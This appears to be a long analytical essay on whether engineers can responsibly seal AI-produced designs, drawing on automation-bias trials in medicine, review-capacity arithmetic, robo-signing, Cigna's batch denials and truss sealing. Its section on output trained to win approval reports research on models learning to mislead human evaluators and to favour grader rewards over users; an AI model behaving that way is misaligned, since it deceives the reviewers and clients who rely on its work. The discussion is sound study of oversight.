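In November 2024, after many inquiries from licensees, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*. The board defined AI software as programs capable of complex tasks "like learning, decision making, and problem solving", but put it in the same category as other software tools. It said licensees should review the output to ensure that it is complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles, use AI only in fields where they are already competent, and protect their clients' data. The board found that existing law adequately covered all this and decided that it did not need new rules.

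A good argument for this approach is that the sealing rules put duties on the licensee. A licensee who seals a dangerous beam has failed in those duties whether a junior, a spreadsheet or an AI system designed it. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2024) points out that AI "cannot be held accountable". If boards described AI as an author in its own right, engineers might argue that some of the responsibility was not theirs. The Hyatt engineers tried to pass responsibility to the steel fabricator, and the court rightly stopped them.

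A general rule is also easier to enforce. If plans lack required safety features, a board can discipline the engineer without finding out whether AI produced them. A rule that applied only to AI would give engineers a reason to hide their use of it, and boards would have to decide what counts as AI in programs that combine it with ordinary calculation. A rule written for the chat systems of 2024 might also have been a poor fit for the agents of 2026. NSPE's ethics board reached a sensible conclusion about the groundwater plans without a special rule for AI.

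This argument works well for liability but is less convincing about control, since an engineer can be fully responsible for a design without having made or understood its main decisions.

### Directing a prompt and directing a design

Zana Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, wrote in October 2025 that AI, remote work and other digital changes were affecting engineering in ways the state's framework "wasn't built to handle". In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025) asked whether an engineer could truly "review and approve" something an algorithm had produced, and answered that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. That is correct under Florida law, but it doesn't explain how the engineer is supposed to be in responsible charge.

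Under Florida's rule, an engineer who leaves a safety decision to others must approve it before anyone implements it. Suppose the engineer's entire prompt to an AI agent is to design a four-storey office building on a given site that complies with the local code. The engineer has chosen the task, and possibly the building's height and use. The agent has made the other decisions and built them into the drawings before the engineer sees them.

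The Florida Board of Professional Engineers also expects engineers to be able to explain how far their control extended and how they used it. An engineer in this case could truthfully claim control over the request and the final check, but very little in between.

Software has made design choices for years, and supporters of the tool view could cite this in reply. A structural program can try hundreds of standard steel beams and select the lightest one that is strong enough. The engineer knows the basis for that choice in advance, having set the load and the limits and told the program to minimise weight. But an agent may choose the load, the limits and the goal as well. If it selects a shallow beam, the engineer can't tell from the drawing whether it considered vibration.

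A stronger reply is that a prompt can contain a lot of direction. An engineer might write twenty pages specifying the loads, structural system, design standards and methods of analysis, and tell the agent to stop whenever it meets an important choice the instructions don't cover. That engineer could control the design more closely than many senior engineers control a junior's work. The objection applies to short prompts and long unsupervised runs, and boards should not assume that everyone who uses an agent works that way.

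It would therefore make more sense to classify each decision than to classify the software. The same system can be a tool when it solves an equation the engineer has set, and work like a subordinate when it proposes a floor load for the engineer to approve. When it produces a complete building design from two sentences of instructions, it is closest to an outside author, so the engineer should have to evaluate or rework the design. California's list of decisions reserved to the engineer would be a good starting point, since it already separates choices that could endanger people from routine drafting and arithmetic.

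This approach would still rely on the engineer to think about each decision. If 40 of the agent's 400 choices could endanger someone, the agent could stop 40 times to ask for approval. At one of those stops, the engineer could ask what the client will keep in the room. But an engineer in a hurry could approve all 40 in a few minutes.

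## What people notice when they approve machine output

An engineer who has plenty of time can still approve the wrong floor load. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or advice when one's own evidence should have led to doubt. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, as Sánchez reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. If the senior engineer remembers the client mentioning an archive but assumes the AI system had a good reason to allow for an office, that is automation bias. A senior engineer who never heard about the archive could make the same mistake without any bias, having no evidence to ignore.

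Anchoring is part of the explanation. People who see an answer before working out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. An engineer who sees a figure of 50 pounds per square foot may ask whether 50 is reasonable for an office, which is easier than asking what the floor will carry.

Reviewers also pay less attention when errors are rare. Suppose an AI system gets one safety decision in 200 wrong, and each building involves 40 such decisions. An engineer who checks every decision will find nothing wrong in about four buildings out of five. After a few months, the engineer can reasonably expect the next check to find nothing, which makes it hard to keep looking carefully.

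Fluent output probably increases automation bias, though Sánchez found no study that directly tested this. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *LAAF* (2026) that a database returns nothing when it has no matching record, while a language model still returns an answer, and that the answer's tone doesn't reliably show whether evidence supports it.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's decision with a known diagnosis. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

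When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists did better, falling from 82.3 to 45.5 percent, but they still rated most of these mammograms incorrectly.

The experiment had no real patients, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use. Sánchez therefore warns against using the experiment's figures to estimate the effect in real screening. The true effect could be larger or smaller. Radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions may have become warier than they would be with a system that is nearly always right.

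Another study tracked the eye movements of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 cases, with and without AI prompts marking suspicious areas. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. When the AI missed a cancer, it marked nothing, so the readers had no wrong answer to dispute. An AI system that lists possible problems with a set of plans could likewise make an engineer less likely to notice the archive if it leaves the archive off the list.

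Some of this problem predates AI, since a senior engineer can also trust a capable junior too much. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system.

### Doctors checking language models

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

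Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. The course didn't fully protect the doctors from the errors, and although it may have helped, the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The doctors had only twelve and a half minutes per case, so haste may explain some of the loss.

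In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 physicians in dermatology did better when an AI system showed its sources. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physician judged whether those sources supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

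The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The physicians improved, but the result is less encouraging for the idea that a human check improves the machine's work. The study's counts imply that the AI system's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent. Accepting every AI answer unread would therefore have been more accurate on average than letting the physicians decide.

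The physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. In 61 decisions they stayed wrong although the system had given the right answer. A sign-off might still be worth having if it lowers average accuracy slightly but prevents the most dangerous mistakes. The study can't show whether it does, because it counted all errors equally.

When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the researchers did not assign the sources at random, the AI's wrong answers with convincing sources may have come on harder questions.

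Following the sources was usually sensible. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a source supported the AI's answer, that answer was right 92.9 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent otherwise. But a source can be genuine and still not fit the case. An AI system could justify the 50-pound allowance for an archive room by correctly citing a building code's clause on offices. An engineer who looked up the clause would find that figure, even though the clause doesn't apply to archives.

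Other trials also found that doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In one by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. *AI Consilium* (2026), a trial by Everett and colleagues, found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but that doctors working with AI had no automatic advantage over AI alone.

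### Where review worked well

The strongest evidence for people working with AI comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that the screen-reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI; an increase could have meant that the higher detection rate was misleading. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

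*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that was also reassuring about wrong advice. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 percent. Pathologists' accuracy fell after they saw the AI's prediction in 32 observations, and the researchers attributed 12 of these declines to pathologists adopting the AI's error. The AI's mistakes therefore misled pathologists far less often than the planted ones misled the radiologists, which shows that people can notice errors even when they are rare.

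Sánchez suggests that results may differ because some AI output takes more effort to check. In mammography, the AI marks a place on the image and the radiologist looks at it. Checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits a finding cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. In engineering, a program that circles an overloaded connection is like the mammography system. An agent that delivers a finished building design is more like the language model, and its work takes far more effort to review.

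Doctors at work don't simply copy what AI gives them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers hospital pilots in which AI drafted replies to patients' messages. Clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, researchers could not distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. That is evidence against copying, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

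### How often users approve an agent's requests

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests. In the paper's own survey of software practitioners, 47.7 percent believed they read such requests carefully. One participant said there was no way to go through them all.

The 93 percent approval rate doesn't show how many of the approvals were rubber stamps. If 95 percent of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 95 percent of them. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone would have to measure how many of the harmful requests they approve, for instance by planting some.

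*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and computer files, and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request left out information users needed. For example, a request to run a setup script gives the script's name but not the code inside it, which could do almost anything. Because the study looked only at cases where something had gone wrong, it can't show how often approval works.

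Uninformative requests would cause the same trouble in engineering. An agent might ask the engineer to approve "office floor, 50 pounds per square foot". The engineer could read the request carefully and still approve the wrong load, because it shows the agent's conclusion but leaves out how the client will use the room.

Evidence from software is mixed on whether a second AI system would help engineers check the first. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of an AI-written review. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. In a separate study of 4,335 proposed code changes at work, developers acted on many of the AI's comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and the changes took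 longer to complete. Neither study measured how well people find faults in code that AI wrote, but both suggest that a list of AI comments about labels and dimensions could draw an engineer's attention away from the loads.

### Why a junior's work can be easier to check

A reviewer can usually learn something from how a junior engineer's work looks. The junior may have left a question mark beside a load, or tried three versions of one connection and only one of the others. A complete and tidy drawing used to be evidence that somebody had spent many hours on it. AI output all has the same finish, so a reviewer can no longer infer much about care from neatness. AI systems do sometimes express doubt, but as Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, they may hedge about something true and sound certain about something false.

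People's abilities also tend to go together. A junior engineer who can design a frame to resist wind can nearly always read a room label and ask what it means, so a senior engineer can reasonably spend more time checking the frame. An AI system might get the frame right but fail to ask what the label means. A reviewer who concentrates on the difficult parts, as experienced reviewers learn to do, could then miss the error.

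Asking for reasons also works better with a junior than with an AI system. If the senior asks why the allowance is 50 pounds, the junior will probably admit to going by the label. An AI system can produce a persuasive justification afterwards that may not describe how it reached the number. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained significant errors.

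AI systems have some advantages over junior engineers for a reviewer. An engineer can ask an AI system to list all 400 choices it made in a design, then question it about any of them for an hour. But the engineer still has to think of the right questions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the detectability of errors as a separate condition from the overseer's ability to identify them. Even an excellent reviewer needs some sign in the material that something is wrong.

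### Output trained to win approval

Training may also make a language model's errors harder to see. In a common method, people compare the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they preferred. They choose what looks right to them, so training reinforces the errors they miss as much as it reinforces correct answers.

Suppose graders reject 30 percent of building designs that include an open question about a floor load, because the designs look unfinished. When a design uses the wrong load without flagging any uncertainty, they notice only 10 percent of the time. Training an AI on their decisions would then favour unflagged assumptions, although nobody intended that. The percentages are invented, but the same thing would happen whenever graders reject designs for open questions more often than they catch unflagged errors.

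Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar effect with older models. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge short computer programs and answers to reading questions. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at the tasks, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. An engineer with a day to spend would probably be harder to mislead than these evaluators, given their time limits.

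Developers also train models with automatic graders, and a model may learn to satisfy the graders instead of its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers preferred another. Later versions chose the rewarded behavior more often. The run included no safety training, and the researchers created the conflict on purpose, so the result doesn't show that commercial models deceive the people who review their work.

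This kind of training can cause trouble even if the model deceives no one. If graders see only finished drawings, training will tend to remove the faults visible in them. The remaining faults will mostly be ones the graders could not see, and an engineer who reviews the drawings in the same way won't see many of them either.

A stricter grader would help with some errors. If it checked every beam with a structural analysis program, a model could score well only by getting the calculations right. This would make the arithmetic more reliable, but it would not reveal the archive.

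### How far the findings apply to engineers

Engineers have some advantages over the doctors in these experiments. Many of their checks have a definite answer. For example, they can check whether the forces on a beam's supports add up to its load. They can also spend days on a design, call the client or visit the site, while a doctor judging a written case has only what is on the page. A diligent engineer would probably catch more calculation errors than the experiments suggest.

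These advantages matter less for assumptions and omissions, because an engineer who doesn't doubt the load has no reason to call the client. So anchoring and missing warnings should affect engineers in much the same way as doctors.

Licensed engineers are also experienced, and experience seems to protect people somewhat. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, found much less automation bias among those with more training. It included only about 20 residents, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced readers often went wrong.

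Engineers may also take longer than radiologists to learn that they have trusted a system too much. A radiologist who misses a cancer may hear about it within a year or two. A beam too weak for an archive could stand for decades if the shelves stay half empty, and the engineer would count it as another design the AI got right.

The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to practice. Researchers planted errors in a third to a half of the cases in some experiments, and no patients depended on the answers. An engineer who could lose a licence may be more careful. It may also be possible to reduce some of the effects. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, cues about how far to trust each AI recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

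### Whether reviewers keep their skills

People who rely on a seal assume that the engineer was competent when sealing the work. Engineers have usually gained that competence by designing things, and if AI does the designing, some of them may gradually lose it.

The best-known evidence for such a loss is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and their doctors used it for some patients and not for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. Nineteen doctors performed the 1,443 examinations, and each had previously done more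 than 2,000.

Critics have suggested other explanations. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but others may remain. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubted that people with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months; they might instead have changed their habits.

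In a 2025 letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other things. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this is safe only if institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool fails or misleads them. The researchers who ran the study replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed better trials.

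A Norwegian trial then found no clear loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent afterwards. But the statistical uncertainty allows for a fall to about 23 percent, so the trial can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

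The two studies also measured different things, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would be little help to engineers, whose situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors because their firms are unlikely to stop using AI once they depend on it.

Colonoscopy depends on quick visual attention, which may fade faster than engineering knowledge. An engineer who hasn't sized a beam for five years can look up the formula, but might lose the habit of asking what a room is for. That habit comes from choosing loads and sometimes getting them wrong. Working out the loads again during a careful review would maintain it, but reading finished calculations might not. Under sealing rules, a licensed engineer is presumed to be still competent regardless of which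 kind of review they have been doing.

New engineers may face a bigger problem. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found growths in 31.9 percent of examinations before using AI and 39.5 percent while using it. After they stopped, the rate was 36.3 percent, but almost none of that gain over the original rate remained once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Some of these doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement, but it did not clearly show that working with AI taught them to do better without it. A candidate for an engineering licence who spends the required four years of experience approving AI designs could qualify to seal buildings without ever having to choose a floor load.

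## What happens to review when output grows faster than reviewing time

Even a reviewer who never trusts a machine too much has limited time. Review capacity is the amount of work that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given period, and faster drafting does not increase it. The engineer with forty plan sets shows how quickly a shortage of review capacity becomes a problem.

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the engineer has 30 hours a week for review, and each plan set contains 0.2 serious errors on average, or one for every five sets. Suppose also that t hours of review catch this share of the errors in a set:

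1 − e^(−t/3)

Under this formula, the engineer catches about 63 percent of the errors in the first three hours and about 63 percent of the rest in the next three. The engineer can divide the 30 hours among five sets or among all forty.

| | Five sets, 6 hours each | Forty sets, 45 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 86% | 22% |
| Errors missed per set | 0.027 | 0.156 |
| Errors missed per week | 0.14 | 6.2 |
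| Errors caught per week | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The hurried engineer catches twice as many errors as the careful one because there are eight times as many to find. A firm that judged its reviewers by how many errors they reported would conclude that review had improved, even though the number of errors reaching builders had risen about 46-fold.

An AI system that made fewer errors could compensate for the lost reviewing time. Errors per set would have to fall nearly sixfold, to about one in 29 sets, to keep each building as safe as it was under careful review. They would have to fall about 46-fold, to one in 230 sets, to keep the weekly total of missed errors the same. Someone who works in one of the buildings will care mostly about the first figure, while a licensing board or an insurer has more reason to care about the second because it has to deal with all forty buildings.

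Better checking tools could also help. Making the engineer eight times as fast would restore the safety of each set, and making the engineer about sixteen times as fast would restore the weekly total. Neither speedup seems impossible for checking arithmetic, but both seem very optimistic for finding out what a client plans to keep in a room. The two studies of AI-written code reviews are not encouraging either, since the reviews saved developers no time in one, and code changes took longer to complete in the other.

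### What the model leaves out

The formula implies that reviewers with enough hours will catch nearly everything, but people miss some errors even with ample time. If a fifth of the errors leave no trace in the documents, as with the archive, rushing does less damage, but only because careful review catches fewer errors to begin with. The hurried engineer then misses less than three times as many errors per set as the careful one, instead of nearly six times.

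The model also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to understand a building before checking it. If reviewers spend the first half hour of every review on this, the share of errors they catch in a 45-minute review falls from 22 percent to 8 percent, while the share they catch in a six-hour review hardly changes.

Errors in AI output may be correlated. If the system makes the same mistake in all forty sets, an engineer who finds it once can look for it in the other thirty-nine, but an engineer who misses it will put the same fault into forty buildings.

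Finally, the model gives equal weight to all sets and all errors. A real engineer would spend longer on a school than on a garage, and would look first for mistakes that could kill someone. Forty quick reviews could therefore be considerably better than the table indicates, provided the engineer can tell in advance where dangerous mistakes are likely. Even with all these changes to the model, more work in the same number of hours leaves less time for each piece.

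### Four hundred documents a day

Mortgage companies reached this point without AI. In many American states a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and an employee often swears in an affidavit that the borrower is behind on the loan. The judge may then decide the case from the documents, without a trial. "Robo-signing" was the practice of signing such documents automatically, without verifying the facts.

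Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled these documents at GMAC Mortgage, which later became Ally Financial. According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), Stephan routinely signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, certifying personal knowledge he did not have. HUD, the federal housing department, had insured some of the loans.

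Stephan described the work in the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). Outside lawyers drafted each affidavit and filled in the figures. Stephan compared the balance, interest, late charges and escrow with the company's computer records, checked the borrower's name, and signed. He did not read every paragraph or check whether the exhibits were attached. His staff took the signed documents to a notary, who was supposed to have watched him sign them. He had received three days of training for the role, with no written materials.

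He estimated that an affidavit supporting a request for judgment took five to ten minutes. But about 400 documents arrived each day, which would have taken more than 33 hours at five minutes each. Some were deeds and mortgage assignments, which may have taken him much less time. An eight-hour day divided evenly among 400 documents allows 72 seconds for each.

If Stephan did what he described, he could have noticed a wrong balance, but he rubber-stamped the rest of the affidavit. He agreed that, apart from the amounts and the due date, he did not know whether any part of it was true. People who approve too much work probably tend to keep the one check that is quick and drop the others, even though their signature covers the whole document.

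Borrowers' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning him, first in a Florida case in December 2009 and then in a Maine case the following June. Similar sworn statements by employees of several companies prompted state and federal investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement*. The Congressional Oversight Panel's *November Oversight Report* (2010) linked the problem to companies servicing $6.4 trillion in mortgages. Ally suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and said in October that it had found no inappropriate foreclosures so far. Most of its foreclosures could well have been appropriate, since a borrower may be behind on a loan whether or not anybody reads the affidavit, but the courts had been relying on a check that was mostly not taking place.

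In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with Ally and four other companies. The settlement required the companies to hire enough staff for the workload and barred them from paying people by volume, according to Mondaq's *Final Agreement Filed in Attorneys General $25 Billion Settlement With Servicers*. The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014) from a later case also requires the company to ensure that employees have "reasonable time to prepare, verify, and execute" their sworn statements, and bars incentives that encourage undue haste.

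The time requirement addresses what went wrong at GMAC better than the incentive ban does. Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed. He signed so many because so many arrived, and he believed he was following company procedure. But the term sheet does not define how many minutes are reasonable, so an investigator would have to argue the point in each case.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

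At the health insurer Cigna, doctors approved decisions that software had in effect already made. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PXDX, which checks each test or procedure against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do fifty.

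Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims. Former employees said the doctors did not see the patients' records, so nothing in those records could have changed a decision.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because there was no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so its doctors would seldom have learned about their mistakes.

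Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

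Muney's argument has some force. If the list is medically sound, paying a doctor to read every file will be expensive, and the doctor will mostly agree with the list. Medicare and Medicaid already use software to stop payment on wrongly coded claims. But they don't use it to reject claims on medical grounds, and the law requires a doctor for medical judgement. An insurer that thinks software can decide these claims alone could ask legislators to allow it. Adding a doctor's signature to the software's decision makes patients think someone has considered their case.

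Slow review had also unintentionally protected patients by limiting the number of denials. Handling a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small claims. Once a denial took about a second, refusing those claims became worthwhile. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

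The system had been running for more than a decade before the news organisations obtained the internal records and talked to former employees. ProPublica later reported a congressional inquiry into it. A letter to Cigna from that inquiry compared PXDX denials with denials of treatment that needed advance approval, about 80 percent of which were overturned. The comparison is suggestive at best, because disputes over expensive treatment may be very different from disputes over a blood test.

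Advance approvals also came with time pressure. An article posted by PNHP, an American physicians' group, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for each approval. Some of the company's doctors complained that they could not do the job well at that speed, so even four minutes, 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds, may have been too short.

### Ninety-one truss drawings under one seal

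Engineers also approve machine-made designs in bulk, sometimes properly. The roofs of most American houses are held up by trusses, which are triangular timber frames. Truss factories design them with software from companies such as MiTek, and when a building department wants sealed drawings, the factory often asks MiTek's engineers to seal them.

In February 2025, a MiTek engineer, Zhao (2025), sealed truss drawings numbered R86730494 to R86730584 for one building, according to a permit file from Puyallup, Washington. That makes 91 drawings if the sequence has no gaps, and checking them at five minutes each would take more than seven and a half hours. The file does not show how long the engineer spent, and many trusses in one building are nearly alike, so the number alone is not evidence of carelessness.

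The industry does this openly, but people dispute how to describe it. MiTek's *Open Letter to Our Valued Customers* (2025) warned factories that an inaccurate description could lead to accusations of plan stamping. Many factories assumed that they were sending MiTek a finished design to review. According to the letter, their software sends only the design parameters, and MiTek's engineers then run the design "from scratch" on their own computers, with settings they control. The engineers are therefore sealing work prepared by them or under their direct supervision.

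This is a reasonable defence under rules that treat software as the engineer's tool. But running the same company's software twice on the same parameters will normally produce the same truss, so the second run protects against a factory that has altered its settings, but not against a wrong load. MiTek states in the notice on the sealed drawings that it has not independently verified whether the parameters suit any particular building, and that the building's designer should do so before using the drawings.

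STRUCTURE magazine's *Improving the Practice of Residential Wood Truss Roof Systems* describes how an engineer reviewing a roof found that a technician had chosen the wrong type of small truss. The mistake put the small truss's load in the wrong place on the girders, the larger trusses supporting it, which would have been severely under-designed. The drawings already carried an engineer's stamp, which the reviewer said gave "a false sense of security". The truss designer, also an engineer, understood the mistake as soon as the reviewer explained it, and the factory soon fixed it.

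The seal here covered only the claim that a truss of this shape can carry these loads. An engineer with good software can responsibly make that claim many times a day. The arrangement becomes dangerous when the building's designer sees the seal and assumes that someone has also checked the loads. In the archive example, a sealed truss or beam calculation could be correct for 50 pounds per square foot even if nobody had checked whether that was the right load.

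MiTek's letter clarified the process but announced no change to it. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors has since published an opinion that may affect the earlier step of choosing the loads. In a 2026 issue of its newsletter, *The Standard*, the board concluded that an unlicensed person who works out the loads from a building's construction documents, then designs the roof or floor members and issues the drawings, is practising engineering and needs a licence. The opinion does not mention MiTek or sealed trusses. But if a board applied the same reasoning to a factory technician who decides which loads to enter, a seal added later to the calculation might not be enough.

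### Limits on what one person may review

Some regulators have specified in numbers how much a person can review. Cytotechnologists examine cells under a microscope for signs of cancer, as in Pap tests for cervical cancer. A tired cytotechnologist can miss a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones, and neither the patient nor the laboratory may find out for years.

The federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Roberson (2012), in comments to a federal advisory committee, quotes the regulation as describing this as an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target. At that maximum, an eight-hour day leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who reads slides for only four hours may examine up to 50.

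Most people should have a lower limit than 100. The laboratory's technical supervisor must set a limit for each person, based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. The factors the supervisor must consider include a second examination of 10 percent of the cases that the person read as negative. This is sensible because it can reveal errors in the slides that the person passed. An engineering firm that counted only the faults its reviewers reported would miss errors of this kind, as the example of the hurried engineer showed.

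The limit also has to allow for systems that scan a slide and direct the technologist to the areas most likely to matter. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half if the technologist sees nothing abnormal in those areas. If something looks abnormal, the technologist must examine the whole slide by hand, which adds one full slide to the count. On a day with no abnormalities, a technologist could therefore examine 200 slides, at 2.4 minutes each. Federal guidance accepts a limit above 100 only if the manufacturer's instructions for the device state it, and slides that need a complete manual examination are still limited to 100.

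This is a good model for counting AI-assisted work because the weight depends on what the person still has to do. However, it gives a technologist near the daily limit a reason not to investigate a doubtful cell, since doing so uses a full slide's worth of the remaining allowance and passing the slide as normal uses none. An engineer near the limit of a similar quota would have the same reason not to examine a difficult calculation.

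People in the field have disagreed about the slide limits. Roberson pointed out that the limit of 100 dated from before automated screening, and asked for rules flexible enough to fit new technology. Gill (2012) argued in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any reduction in the existing limits, including the 200 or 170 then allowed for machine-assisted slides, would be an improvement, but that changing the numbers would not be enough. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed standards that would allow at most 80 gynecologic slides a day, or six minutes each. The limit would cover pathologists as well as technologists when they are the first to examine a slide.

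Engineering boards usually don't limit how much work an engineer can seal, but the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors does limit some of its own reviewers. When someone complains that an engineer was incompetent, a technical adviser examines the engineer's work for the board. The board limits how many of these reviews it assigns each adviser per year because it recognises how long a proper examination takes, though it doesn't publish the number in its newsletter. The same reasoning applies to an engineer deciding whether to seal a design, when a dangerous mistake can still be fixed before construction.

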